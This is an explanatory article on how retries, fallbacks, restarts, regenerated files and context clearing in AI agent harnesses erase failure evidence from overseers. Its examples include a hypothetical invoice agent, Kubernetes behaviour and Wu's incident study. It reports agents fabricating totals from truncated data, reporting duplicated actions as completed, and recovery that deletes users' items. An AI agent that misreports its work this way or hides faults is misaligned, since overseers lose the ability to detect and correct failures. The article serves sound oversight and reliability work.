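# How automatic recovery in AI agent systems hides failures from the people who oversee them

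## How an agent system repairs itself and why the repair can remove evidence

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. It might query a database, read the result, write a file and choose its next step. Any of these calls can fail because a network connection drops, a file is corrupted or a busy service rejects the request. The ordinary software around the model therefore contains code that recovers without human involvement. It repeats the failed call or switches to a substitute, restarts a crashed process, or replaces a broken file with a new one.

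Engineers were building this kind of recovery into computers decades before language models, so that small faults would not stop a service. A repair that clears away the error message and the broken file keeps the system running, but it also removes the evidence that could have shown the people responsible for the system that something had gone wrong. This involves no intent to deceive, since the code is doing what its programmers wrote it to do.

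### The layers and the people who watch them

The model only produces text, including requests to run tools, and the harness turns those requests into actions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the formula "agent = model + harness", so the harness is everything except the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) is stricter and requires four parts: the loop, an interface to tools, management of the context (the text the model can see at a given moment), and controls such as limits and checks. The layer beneath the harness contains the tools, such as databases and web services, and the memory and configuration files that persist between runs. The lowest layer is the machines, with their operating systems and the schedulers that start jobs at night.

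A fault changes form as it moves up through these layers. A full disk becomes a write error in the database, then a line of text in the harness. The model receives only what the harness passes on, which may be nothing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that fails to correct a bug because it does not see all the error messages in the terminal.

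The harness matters most for evidence. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists storing state and recovering from failures among the harness's jobs, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, puts logs and traces in the same store as the agent's memory records and checkpoints. The same code therefore often carries out a repair and determines whether the repair is recorded.

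An overseer is anyone responsible for noticing and correcting what the system does wrong, such as the operator who keeps it running, a safety team, an auditor or a regulator. Most overseers work from records. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, describes records such as logs, metrics and traces. Logs are dated lines of text. Metrics are numbers tracked over time, such as the share of calls that fail. A trace shows which operation called which and how long each took. Each operation in a trace is called a span. Agent systems also have a transcript, which contains the messages, reasoning and tool results that passed through the model. Observability is how well someone can work out a system's internal condition from these records. The records exist only where a programmer wrote code to produce them.

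An overseer can also read the finished output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents eight weeks of failures in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac. Although the system had 4,286 automated tests, a person looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the failures that had gone unnoticed. This figure is not a general rate, because it comes from one system with an attentive owner and excludes failures the tests caught in time. It still gives good reason to treat the output as a source of evidence.

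### One night of invoices

Every night, a hypothetical company runs an agent that matches new supplier invoices to purchase orders and approves the ones that agree. In the morning, an accounts clerk reads the agent's report and an engineer glances at a dashboard.

| Time | What happened | What the records show in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent asks for the open purchase orders. The database has too much to do, and the read times out. The harness tries again and gets the full list. | A successful read, a little slow |
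| 02:01 | The harness opens the agent's memory file, which holds notes from earlier nights, among them eleven suppliers whose invoices staff have disputed. The file is unreadable. The harness writes a blank one over it. | One line in a log on the server, which nobody opens |
| 02:02 | The agent asks for the day's 1,200 invoices. The same struggling database returns 600 of them with a success code. | A successful read |
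| 02:09 | The agent approves the invoices that match, including some from the disputed suppliers, and writes its report. | "Reconciliation complete", and a green mark on the dashboard |

The half-delivered data has close parallels in experiments. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke agents' tools and compared the agents' answers with the truth. In one run, a read returned half the rows, and the agent reported total revenue "across all rows" as 32,000 when the correct total was 48,750. They call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first sees it, with no retry and no warning. In the tests reported in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents with no guard against such faults gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulted runs.

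A "complete" status is only as reliable as the code that writes it. Wu describes a weekly review job whose model call failed. A fallback (a different and usually worse mechanism that takes over after the first one fails) then used leftover headings as the review. The job's status file recorded that the model had done the work, because the code wrote that value every time.

The timeout itself did no damage, because the second attempt retrieved every purchase order. But the timeout was the first sign of the overload that cut the invoice list in half two minutes later, and an engineer who discovers the missing invoices after three weeks will want to know about it.

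### Fault, repaired failure, silent failure, incident

Engineers have long had standard terms for these steps. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as a departure from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of the error. On the invoice night, the overload was the fault, the list of 600 was the error, and the misleading report was the failure. The chain repeats at every level, because one component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it. The database's failure at 02:00, for example, was only a fault for the agent system.

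A looser vocabulary is enough for overseeing agents. A fault is something that goes wrong inside the system, whether or not it affects anyone outside. A repaired failure is a fault that automatic recovery dealt with, so the task still appeared to succeed. A silent failure, following Wu, is one whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. Its silence time runs from when the failure starts to when a person learns of it. Silence times in Wu's collection ranged from 13 hours to 60 days.

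A failure can be repaired, silent, or both. The 02:00 timeout was both. If the harness had sent the engineer a usable note, the timeout would have been repaired but not silent. The missing invoices were a silent failure that nothing repaired, because no part of the system had detected it.

"Silent failure" also has other meanings. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses it for security flaws that standard checks miss, and counts 170 in 1,030 recorded agent runs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for a gradual slide into disorder under normal operation. Avižienis and colleagues used it for a system delivering no output at all, which is nearly the opposite.

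Ezell and colleagues use "incident" for events in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm, and they quote the OECD's companion term, "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to harm. The invoice night is a hazard until the company pays a bill it should have refused. The timeout alone is hardly even a hazard, so a reporting scheme built around incidents would not collect it. Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation collects near-misses as well as accidents, and a repaired failure is often the closest thing an agent system has to a near-miss.

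### Loud, quiet, and some older terms

A fail-loud system reports a fault at once, often by stopping, while a fail-quiet system carries on without drawing attention to the fault. Both terms describe whether people find out about the fault. Similar older terms are misleading because they mostly describe what the machine does.

Fail-fast design is the closest to fail-loud. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) describes Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, whose modules either worked correctly or stopped. A stopped module signalled its failure mainly so that a spare could take over within seconds, so a system made entirely of fail-fast parts can still be fail-quiet as a whole.

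A fail-silent component produces nothing when it fails. That is usually easier to notice than a fail-quiet one: if the invoice agent had been fail-silent there would have been no report, and the clerk would have asked where it was. Programmers muddy this by using "fail silently" for code that catches an error and continues, as Enterprise Craftsmanship's *Fail Fast principle* does. (The sample code there does write the error to a log. Whether anyone reads the log is another matter.)

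A fail-safe system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, whether or not it reports them. A fault-tolerant system avoids failures of service even when faults occur, and it may or may not report the faults it tolerates. Avižienis and colleagues give "self-repair" and "self-healing" as synonyms for fault tolerance.

### Never created, created where nobody looks, deleted

The timeout at 02:00 left no error record, which can happen even when a harness follows good practice. OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors* states that errors the software retried or handled, allowing the operation to finish, "SHOULD NOT be recorded on spans or metrics that describe this operation". OpenTelemetry's *Exceptions* likewise calls for recording an exception on a span only if it is still unhandled when the span ends. This is reasonable for an error rate meant to reflect what callers experienced,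 because the caller did get an answer. The wording also allows a harness to give each attempt its own span, where a failed attempt can be recorded as an error. The invoice harness wraps both attempts in one span, so the timeout isn't recorded.

Automatic repair can remove evidence that investigators need. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a record of the full chain of execution, including state changes and intermediate outputs, as a foundational control because it lets investigators reconstruct what led to a failure. If the harness never recorded the first attempt, nobody can reconstruct it.

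Evidence of a failure too often sits where nobody looks. In one of Wu's cases, a component could not find a file it needed and fell back to a mode without filtering. It logged the fallback, but nobody noticed for five days. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) discusses a related distinction in the EU AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging, while Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee them during use. The paper observes that keeping a log does not fulfil the duty of oversight. The invoice system's log line about the memory file might help meet the logging requirement, but it did not help the engineer that morning.

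The harness overwrote the damaged memory file with the blank one. The surviving log line records that the file was unreadable, but an investigator cannot learn from it which suppliers were on the list, or whether a crash had cut the file short or someone had tampered with it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting security incidents, includes the state of an agent's memory among the things a full description of the agent may contain, and names memory poisoning as a form of attack. Saving a copy of the damaged file before replacing it would help, much as Gray's operators spent about five minutes saving a copy of a failed system's state for later analysis before restarting it.

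Someone who investigates later can still find a log line that nobody read, provided the system keeps its logs long enough. Evidence of the timeout and the damaged file would survive only if someone had changed the harness to keep it before the fault occurred.

### Hiding a fault from the user and hiding it from the overseer

Much of this hiding is intended. The accounts clerk has no use for a message about a thirty-second database timeout, and would soon stop reading a report full of them. But the message is useful to the engineer responsible for the database, and the system can send it to the engineer without showing it to the clerk. The older literature assumed this more than the designers of many agent systems do.

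Gray's paper shows that automatic recovery can leave a record of a fault or make people less likely to report it. To find out how often a retry rescues a program, Gray went through the error logs of a printing service on several dozen Tandem systems and found 132 software faults. In all but one case, a second process took over and succeeded. These recoveries kept the service going, and all of them were logged. The machines could also go more than four hours without power and lose no data, so customers generally did not bother to report power cuts of under an hour, and Gray warned that the company's failure statistics undercounted them.

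Avižienis and colleagues give a technical reason to keep the overseer informed. When spare components silently make up for broken ones, nobody can see the working spares running out, perhaps until the next fault would be fatal. Designers therefore usually pair this masking with error detection. Similarly, OpenTelemetry's guidance is that its own libraries should log any error they suppress that the user would otherwise have seen.

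The separation is hardest to keep in small systems, where the user and overseer are often the same person. Wu's assistant had one human operator, who also received its messages. When the same person uses the finished output and relies on it to oversee the system, a repair that makes the output look normal also removes the sign of failure they were most likely to notice.

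## Tracing what retries, fallbacks and rewritten error messages hide

A failed call passes through several layers of code before a person learns of it, and each layer may retry it, replace its result or reword its error. An investigator can find out what an overseer can still see by starting at the lowest layer and recording what retries the call, what substitute the code uses if the retries fail, and what that layer passes to the one above.

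Suppose the invoice agent needs today's euro exchange rate, and the currency service is overloaded and returns an error.

| Layer | Retries | Substitute | What the layer above receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client library for the currency service | Three, a few seconds apart | None | "Request failed", without the service's explanation |
| Tool wrapper (the code that presents the service to the model as a tool) | None | Yesterday's saved rate | A rate and a success code |
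| Harness | None, because it received a success | None | The rate |
| Model | None | None | A report of invoices converted "at today's rate" |
| Nightly scheduler | None, because the job finished | None | A green mark on the dashboard |

The wrapper turns the error into a success, and no layer above it has any trace of the fault. An engineer working down from the dashboard will find three layers that all worked correctly, and may well stop there.

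Information often goes missing this low in the stack. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 biology databases and similar resources that agents reach through a toolkit called ToolUniverse, looking for calls that appeared to succeed but returned incomplete or misleading information. The team confirmed 91 cases by hand, of which 52 arose in the resources' programming interfaces and 25 in the wrappers around them. The agent generally reported an outright failure, such as a refused login, but often passed on truncated results without comment. The test cases came from discrepancies the team had already spotted in documentation and code, so the 91 cases are better evidence of where information disappears than of how often.

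### Retry, parallel retry, failover and fallback

Engineers often use "retry" for several different repairs. Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, distinguishes four kinds. A retry performs the failed activity again, immediately or after a delay. A proactive or parallel retry runs the activity several times in parallel and uses the first result. Failover sends the activity to a different copy of the same service. Fallback uses a different mechanism to get the same result.

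What goes missing depends on the repair. An ordinary retry can lose the first error. With parallel retries, one attempt can fail every time without anybody noticing, because another always answers. Failover can conceal that the system is running on its last spare. Fallback can conceal a change in the answer itself, as yesterday's exchange rate does. (If the substitute were just as good, Gabrielson points out, engineers would use it all the time.)

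Gabrielson's main example is an outage of Amazon's retail website around 2001. A new feature showed current shipping speeds beside every product, and some pages listed 25 products or more. The supply-chain database that held this data could not keep up with the requests, so the team added a cache, a store of recent answers, to each web server. If a server's cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

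This arrangement worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, so every web server queried the database, and the database locked up. The web servers were stuck waiting for it, so no pages loaded. Amazon's fulfilment centres relied on the same database, so they stopped work worldwide until engineers fixed the problem.

Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no shipping speeds, a small but visible fault. The fallback would have made a single cache failure hard to notice, because the page would still have looked normal and the load on the database would have risen only slightly. A test that switched off only one cache would also have missed the danger, because the outage required failures on many machines at once. Amazon now almost never uses fallback.

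### Why retrying an agent is different

When a client retries a network request, it normally sends the same request again, and even this can do harm. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* warns that when a request times out, the service may have done the work and only the reply got lost. When several layers each retry, the number of requests also multiplies.

Agents add a further difficulty because the model writes its actions afresh on each attempt. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) distinguishes a logical operation, such as paying an invoice, from the attempts to carry it out. In its simplest example, the payment goes through but the acknowledgement never arrives, so the software pays the invoice again. The paper adds that if the operation is not deterministic, the second attempt may have a different effect instead of duplicating the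 first.

Imagine the invoice agent has to tell a supplier that invoice 4471 is on hold. On the first attempt, it emails the supplier to ask for a corrected invoice by Friday, and then the process crashes. The scheduler restarts the failed job with an empty transcript. This time the model picks a credit note as the simpler option, emails the supplier to ask for one, and finishes. The harness saves each transcript under its job number, so the second replaces the first.

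The surviving transcript shows a successful job that sent one email, but the supplier has two emails with conflicting instructions. When the supplier complains, an engineer who checks the transcript will reasonably conclude that the supplier is mistaken, because everything in the transcript is true. The other email probably still appears in the mail server's log. To find the side effects of abandoned attempts, an investigator has to compare the transcripts with the records of the outside services the agent changed.

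In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured how often recovery does damage. They searched recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents operate by writing code, for blocks of code that failed after making at least one change. In about 70% of 1,897 such cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued the changes again. From a sample, the researchers confirmed 143 partly completed blocks whose outcomes they could judge. In 30 of these, the recovery did harm that remained when the run ended. After weighting the sample to represent the full set, they put the rate at about one recovery in four.

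In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated something it had already done. In the other 10, it deleted things the user had, such as the contents of a shopping cart, or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the confirmed cases come from one simulated shopping app, and more than half come from a single model setup, so the one-in-four figure is rough. The researchers caution that some of the new mistakes may have been ordinary planning errors that happened to follow a failure.

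A wrong history can also mislead the agent that takes over. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents just after a database write, edited the record of that write, and let a model continue. When the write had taken effect, the model completed 49% of tasks if the record reported success and 38% if it reported failure. A missing transcript differs from a false failure message, but it can also leave the agent on the second attempt believing that a completed action never happened, in this case the email to the supplier.

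### Retries the model never sees

The client library in the exchange-rate example retried without informing the model. This rarely matters for a call that only reads data. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested calls that change something. Agents had to publish posts, charge customers and send emails through simulated services that sometimes failed, and Li checked the results against a ledger of every action the services had performed. When a client library silently retried timeouts and server errors up to three times, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

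The strongest models usually checked whether a timed-out action had gone through before repeating it. A hidden retry prevents the model from checking first, because the duplicate already exists by the time the model sees a reply. The agents' reports were also little help to an overseer. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

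Some harnesses limit retries for this reason. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, retries temporary failures in its requests to the model up to ten times. But if a response breaks off after the model has completed a tool call, Claude Code keeps the finished part and continues from there, because requesting the whole response again could run the same call twice. It usually displays a notice that the response may be incomplete. An AWS toolkit for workflows that resume from checkpoints instead re-runs any interrupted step by default. Its documentation requires the code inside each step to be safe to run more than once, which is not true of a step in which an agent sends emails.

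### What idempotency solves and what it leaves

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "on hold" is idempotent, while sending an email is not. A service can make an operation safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label the caller attaches to a request and reuses on every repeat. The service answers each repeat with its original response, according to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*.

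In Li's tests, allowing a key on every change cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. Trofimov and Novikov found no detectable benefit in a pilot of 17 runs, because the model created a new key when it rewrote its code. Their pilot used one small model. Li's agents were mostly stronger and were repeating a single call they could still see, which is easier than tracking keys across a rewritten program. In the email example, the second attempt starts with an empty transcript, so no model, however capable, could reuse the first key.

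The harness can generate the key instead. AWS recommends hashing the workflow's ID, the type of task and the request body, which produces the same short code whenever the inputs are the same. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a similar method. Neither would stop the second email, because a differently worded message produces a different key.

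Trofimov and Novikov estimated that matching on content would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 runs, it would also have matched changes that the task required, such as putting a product back into a cart after emptying it. A key tied to the action's purpose, such as "hold notice, invoice 4471", would still match after rewording. Li likewise suggests that the harness fix one key for each intended action. With such keys, someone has to decide in advance what counts as the same action.

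Many tools don't accept an idempotency key. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets publishers mark a tool as idempotent, but the mark is only a hint and doesn't supply a key. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 published tools and found that 26% had none of the standard hints about their behaviour.

Without a key, the harness or the model can check whether the action went through before repeating it. This can fail when the first request is still on its way. The leading models in Li's tests produced duplicates in 56% of such runs, typically because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again just before the original arrived.

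Idempotency also does not prevent a wrong action the first time, and it does not preserve evidence of failures. A retry does not charge the customer twice, but it gets the same response as the original request. If the log holds only that final response, the engineer sees an ordinary success and does not learn that the connection is failing.

### Which model did the work

A harness can also fall back to a different model. Nous Research's *Fallback Providers* describes how the Hermes agent switches to a backup provider and model mid-session when the main provider is overloaded or rejects the agent's credentials. The conversation continues, so one transcript can contain output from two models.

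Whether a reader can tell them apart depends on where the harness records the switch. Wu's assistant runs on OpenClaw, which first tries other stored credentials for the same provider and then moves to the next model on a list, according to its *Model failover* documentation. OpenClaw posts a notice when a session switches to a substitute model and another when it switches back, but none in between. Someone who opens a long session in the middle therefore sees only the replies. A status command shows which model is active now, but not which one was active during last Tuesday's approvals.

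Anthropic uses a clearer method when Claude re-runs a blocked request on a less capable model. The user sees a notice, and a label on the response names the model that answered, so someone who reads only that response can still tell which model wrote it.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends lists of substitute models for agents and advises telling users when quality drops. Overseers need to know which model ran, not just that quality dropped. If a weaker substitute approved forty bad invoices and the record names only the configured model, engineers will test the configured model and may find nothing wrong with it.

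### Wu's incidents and the "HTTP 502" alert

Wu's draft study, dated June 2026, shows what happens when a fallback and a reworded error combine. It covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June. Each affected the live system, went unflagged for a period while every automated indicator stayed green, and was later analyzed in full in writing. Wu groups the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

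| Class | How the error escaped notice | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Correct code ran on a system that behaved differently from the one used for testing | 1 |
| Wrong assumptions | The code expected a file location or input format that the live system did not have | 4 |
| Swallowing and dilution | A layer discarded the error or passed it on without its cause | 5 |
| Fabrication | A model or a fallback turned errors or stray text into plausible false output | 4 |
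| Omission and blind spots | Someone skipped a setup step, or a blocked diagnostic tool returned nothing and the result looked normal | 8 |

Like Wu's other figures, these counts come from one system. Its two operators, Wu and Anthropic's model Claude, classified the incidents without independent annotators, and Claude drafted the manuscript under Wu's supervision. The collection also leaves out any failure still undiscovered when it ended. The individual cases are more useful than the totals, because Wu traces each one through the code and has published the analyses.

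In one of the dilution cases, the assistant's evening digest failed two days in a row. The alert read "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", a generic message meaning that one server received a bad response from another. Earlier, the main model provider had failed repeatedly, and a circuit breaker had stopped all calls to it. (A circuit breaker is code that blocks requests to a service once its failures pass a threshold. Brooker warns in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that it can also cut off the parts of a service that still work.) Jobs then went to a fallback provider on a free plan, and the daytime jobs used up its quota before the digest ran.

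The cause of the failure was in the body of the fallback provider's response. The adapter, which handles the assistant's calls to model providers, wrapped that response in a 502 error. The proxy above it read only the error's short description, which the client program then reduced to a status code and a standard phrase. Each step was reasonable on its own, but the alert that reached Wu contained nothing to act on.

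The fallback had already delayed the warning, because jobs could continue without the main provider until the substitute's free quota ran out. Even then, the error message named neither provider and did not mention a quota. Wu's remedy was a rule that every layer must pass on the original cause. The rule matters more in an agent system than in most software, because the next reader of an error that omits its cause may be a model, which can invent an explanation.

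## Tracing what restarts, regenerated defaults and cleared context delete

Restarting a component, rebuilding a sandbox or regenerating a file replaces what failed and deletes any trace of the cause inside it, whereas a retry leaves the failed component in place for an engineer to examine if they arrive in time. What an investigator can recover depends on where the system stored each piece of evidence and how long that storage lasts.

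### Crash-only software

Many software faults are temporary and go away after a restart, such as those caused by two requests arriving at the same moment or by memory slowly filling up. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) bases a design for internet services on this. A crash-only program can stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. The switch that stops it is outside the program, so the switch works however badly the program is behaving. In most software, recovery code rarely runs and is hard to test, but a crash-only program runs it at every start. The program keeps important data in a dedicated store, such as a database, and loses everything else when it stops. An early prototype that restarted small parts of itself completed 78% more requests under faults than a version without these restarts.

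Restarting a failed program works because it returns the program to a known state. But it also discards the old state, which was the best evidence of what caused the failure. That state included the request the program was handling, the contents of its memory and its half-finished work. Unless someone copied it first, an engineer who examines the restarted program finds a healthy process.

The design gives recovery much higher priority than diagnosis. Candea and Fox allow a recovery manager to restart a component on suspicion alone, because restarting a healthy one causes so little disruption. A restart in the log doesn't prove that anything was wrong. They class access logs as data a system could sacrifice for correctness or performance. Their prototype also holds back new requests during recovery, so customers experience a short outage as a slow reply.

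Candea and Fox were writing about services that handle short requests, most of them safe to repeat, and they leave corrupted data to other mechanisms. Agents fit this description poorly. An agent may work for an hour and send emails along the way, and if its memory file is corrupt, every restart loads it again.

Sometimes the restart doesn't work. The gateway that carries messages to and from Wu's assistant was once down for nine hours. Two alarms failed to reach anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway was healthy.

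### What Kubernetes keeps after a restart

Suppose the company runs its invoice agent on Kubernetes, widely used open-source software for running programs across many machines. Each program runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. A pod is a group of one or more containers that stays on one machine for as long as it exists.

When a container crashes, Kubernetes restarts it by default. If it keeps crashing, the delay before each restart grows from 10 seconds to a maximum of five minutes, according to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*. Three other pages of the documentation, Kubernetes' *Volumes*, Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture* and Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver*, cover most of what an investigator could still find afterwards. These are the defaults in versions 1.35 and 1.36:

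| Evidence | After a container restart | After Kubernetes deletes the pod |
|---|---|---|
| Files the program wrote inside its container | Gone | Gone |
| Files in the pod's temporary shared storage (an "emptyDir" volume) | Still there | Gone |
| Files in a persistent volume | Still there | Still there |
| The container's log | Only the log of the latest crashed container | Gone |
| Exit code and stated reason for the crash | Only those of the latest crash | Gone |
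| Events, which are short notices such as "restarted container" | Still there for one hour | Still there for one hour |

If the agent's container crashes at 02:05 and again at 02:06, then runs to the end, the engineer who arrives at nine will find a pod restart count of two and only the second crash's log. The first crash's log may well have been more useful, since something that crash left half done could have caused the second. The Kubernetes events will have expired at about 03:00. Operators who run their own Kubernetes can keep events for longer, but AWS's *Managing Kubernetes control plane events in Amazon EKS* describes the one-hour limit on Amazon's managed version as fixed.

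Kubernetes also splits long logs. It starts a new log file after 10 mebibytes (about 10 million characters of plain English text) and keeps up to five files per container, but the standard command for reading logs returns only the newest file. If an agent prints whole tool results into its log overnight, that command could omit the earliest entries by morning.

Engineers can raise the number of dead containers that Kubernetes keeps, as Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes. A program can also leave a short note about a fatal error, called a termination message, if it has time to write one. Kubernetes' *Determine the Reason for Pod Failure* recommends copying this note into the ordinary logs as well. Sending logs to storage that outlives containers, pods and machines is more dependable. Kubernetes recommends this but has no such storage built in, so a company that installs Kubernetes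 alone has only what is in the table.

The restart count is the easiest sign to check, but people can still miss it. After a container has run for ten minutes without trouble, Kubernetes resets the restart delay and treats the next crash as the first. An agent that crashes every half hour therefore never builds up a long delay, and anyone who glances at its status will nearly always see "Running".

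A newer feature restarts every container in a pod together, including the healthy ones. Kubernetes switched it on by default in version 1.36, but only pods configured to use it are affected. The pod keeps its identity and storage, so this preserves more than deleting the pod would. But Kubernetes kills the containers almost at once and skips their preStop hooks, the code a container can run just before it shuts down. If the agent's container uses that hook to upload its transcript, the unsent part may be lost. Google's *In-place pod restarts* (2026) advises that monitoring tools should allow for setup steps running again and should not treat them as a new deployment. This is sensible as long as the tools still record the restart.

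### Rebuilding the sandbox and returning to a checkpoint

Agents that write and run code usually do it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can reach. If the agent breaks the sandbox, for example by installing an incompatible library, the simplest repair is to destroy it and build another from the original image. The new sandbox works because it has none of the agent's changes. But destroying the old one deletes the agent's scripts, installed libraries and unfinished output, along with any record in the sandbox of which one caused the failure. An investigator can recover only what the harness stored elsewhere.

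The replacement can also be hard to recognise as a replacement. A new Kubernetes pod can have the same name as the old one, with only a long identifier to tell them apart. Its restart count begins at zero, so someone scanning the list of pods would see the invoice agent running with no restarts.

A pod can leave more evidence of a failure if Kubernetes doesn't try to recover it. If engineers set a job's restart policy to "Never", a crashed container stays down and the pod remains in the list, marked "Failed", until a person or a cleanup process removes it. The job also stops, so this setting makes sense only when the evidence matters more than finishing the work.

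Returning to a checkpoint loses less, because the system saves a copy of its state at intervals and, after a failure, loads the latest copy and carries on from there. Kubernetes' *KEP-5532*, the design proposal for restarting all of a pod's containers, gives the example of machine-learning training, where a watcher process restarts a failed worker from the previous checkpoint. This suits training, because the worker can repeat the lost calculations without affecting anyone. But if an agent has acted on the outside world since the checkpoint, going back erases its own record of those actions without undoing them.

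A checkpoint can also preserve the fault. If the harness had saved one at 02:03 on the invoice night and the agent had crashed at 02:05, the rollback would have restored the half-length invoice list as part of a known good state. Many harnesses keep their error log in the same place as the agent's working state, so a rollback erases the record of the crash too. To investigate, an engineer needs the log stored separately, and preferably a copy of the state the rollback replaced.

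Checkpointing may soon be easier to add. Version 1.37 of Kubernetes, released on 26 August 2026, has early experimental support for saving and restoring whole pods, as the newsletter Last Week in Kubernetes Development reported.

### Blank files and default settings

In default-state regeneration, a program that can't find or read a configuration, memory or working file writes a new one from a template and continues. Programmers usually write this code for a program's first run, when no file exists yet, but the same code also runs when an existing file has disappeared.

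When a Kubernetes pod mounts a file from its host machine, the "File" setting requires the file to exist already, while "FileOrCreate" has Kubernetes create an empty file if there isn't one. An engineer who chooses "FileOrCreate" to make installation easier has also chosen to have the file replaced with an empty one if it disappears two years later.

The invoice agent's new memory file has the right name and format. It is identical to the file of an agent on its first night, and after a week of new notes it won't look empty. The remaining clues are the file's creation date and the one line in the server log. A backup could restore the record of the eleven disputed suppliers, but only if the backup program hasn't already replaced its good copy with the blank one.

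Regenerated settings can be more dangerous than a blank memory, because a default may be less restrictive than the setting it replaces. Suppose the agent's software comes with an approval limit of €10,000 per invoice, and the company cut the limit to €1,000 after a fraud. If the harness regenerates the settings file, the limit goes back to €10,000. No error occurs, and the agent asks the clerk for fewer approvals. The same can happen to any rule that people tightened after something went wrong, because the template predates the change.

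How quickly anyone notices depends on how the program handles an empty file. If the lost file was a list of approved suppliers, the agent will refuse every invoice, and the suppliers will call. If it was a list of blocked suppliers, the agent will pay every supplier, including the blocked ones. Where designers have a choice, a list of approved items is safer to lose.

The component in Wu's system that ran unfiltered for five days had fallen back because it could not find its registry file. It looked in three places, but the deployment process had put the file in a fourth. A companion feature, meant to write health scores for other parts of the system to use, never ran either. The tests passed throughout because their test files were arranged according to the same wrong assumption. Nothing had overwritten the registry, so restoring the filter only required correcting the path.

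### Correcting live settings to match declared ones

Many systems have a written declaration of how they should be set up, and a program that compares it with the live system and changes the system wherever the two differ. Kubernetes works this way, repeatedly comparing each pod's specification with its running containers.

The correction erases the live value, and with it the evidence that somebody or something changed it. An engineer who suspects fraud might lower the approval limit by hand, and the program might raise it again a few minutes later. An intruder might add a scheduled job, and the program might remove it before anyone has read what it did. In both cases, the system ends up matching its declaration exactly. An investigator can recover the erased value only if the program logged it first.

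Wu had good reason to want automatic correction. A daily analysis job had been written, tested and deployed, but it never ran because nobody remembered to add it to the machine's schedule. Wu's solution was a program that compared the list of declared jobs with the live schedule at every audit. It would only raise alerts at first, but could change the schedule itself after a week without any differences.

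The program then caused a fault of its own by putting a duplicate entry into the live schedule, and the duplicate came back three times. Wu attributes this to the combination of an audit that was allowed to make changes, a job listed by its bare name, and a mismatch in format. Apparently the audit failed to recognise that the job was already scheduled and added it again. Deleting the duplicate by hand would not have helped for long, since the next audit could put it back.

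Wu changed the audit to only report the changes it would make, and adopted a rule that audits never modify anything. The rule protects evidence as well as the schedule. If an audit finds a difference, fixes it and then reports that everything matches, the report is accurate, but the overseer still doesn't know that anything was wrong. A system can still correct differences automatically under this rule, as long as the audit records each difference first and a separate program then corrects it.

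### How Claude Code forgot its reasons

Context clearing removes earlier messages, reasoning or tool results from the model's input. Harnesses do it to save money and time as well as to recover from errors. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes a case that began when Anthropic tried to make its coding agent cheaper and faster to resume.

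Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for its previous edits and tool calls are available at each turn. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper. If a session sits idle long enough, the cached text expires, and the next request has to process the whole conversation again. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change designed to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour.

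Because of a bug, the clearing happened again at every later turn. Once a session had been idle for an hour, each request kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was dropped. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic also believes the bug explains complaints that usage limits were running out too fast, because the altered conversations no longer matched the cache.

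The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had gone stale, which made it easy to miss. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One was an internal-only experiment on how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning. This change happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version customers had.

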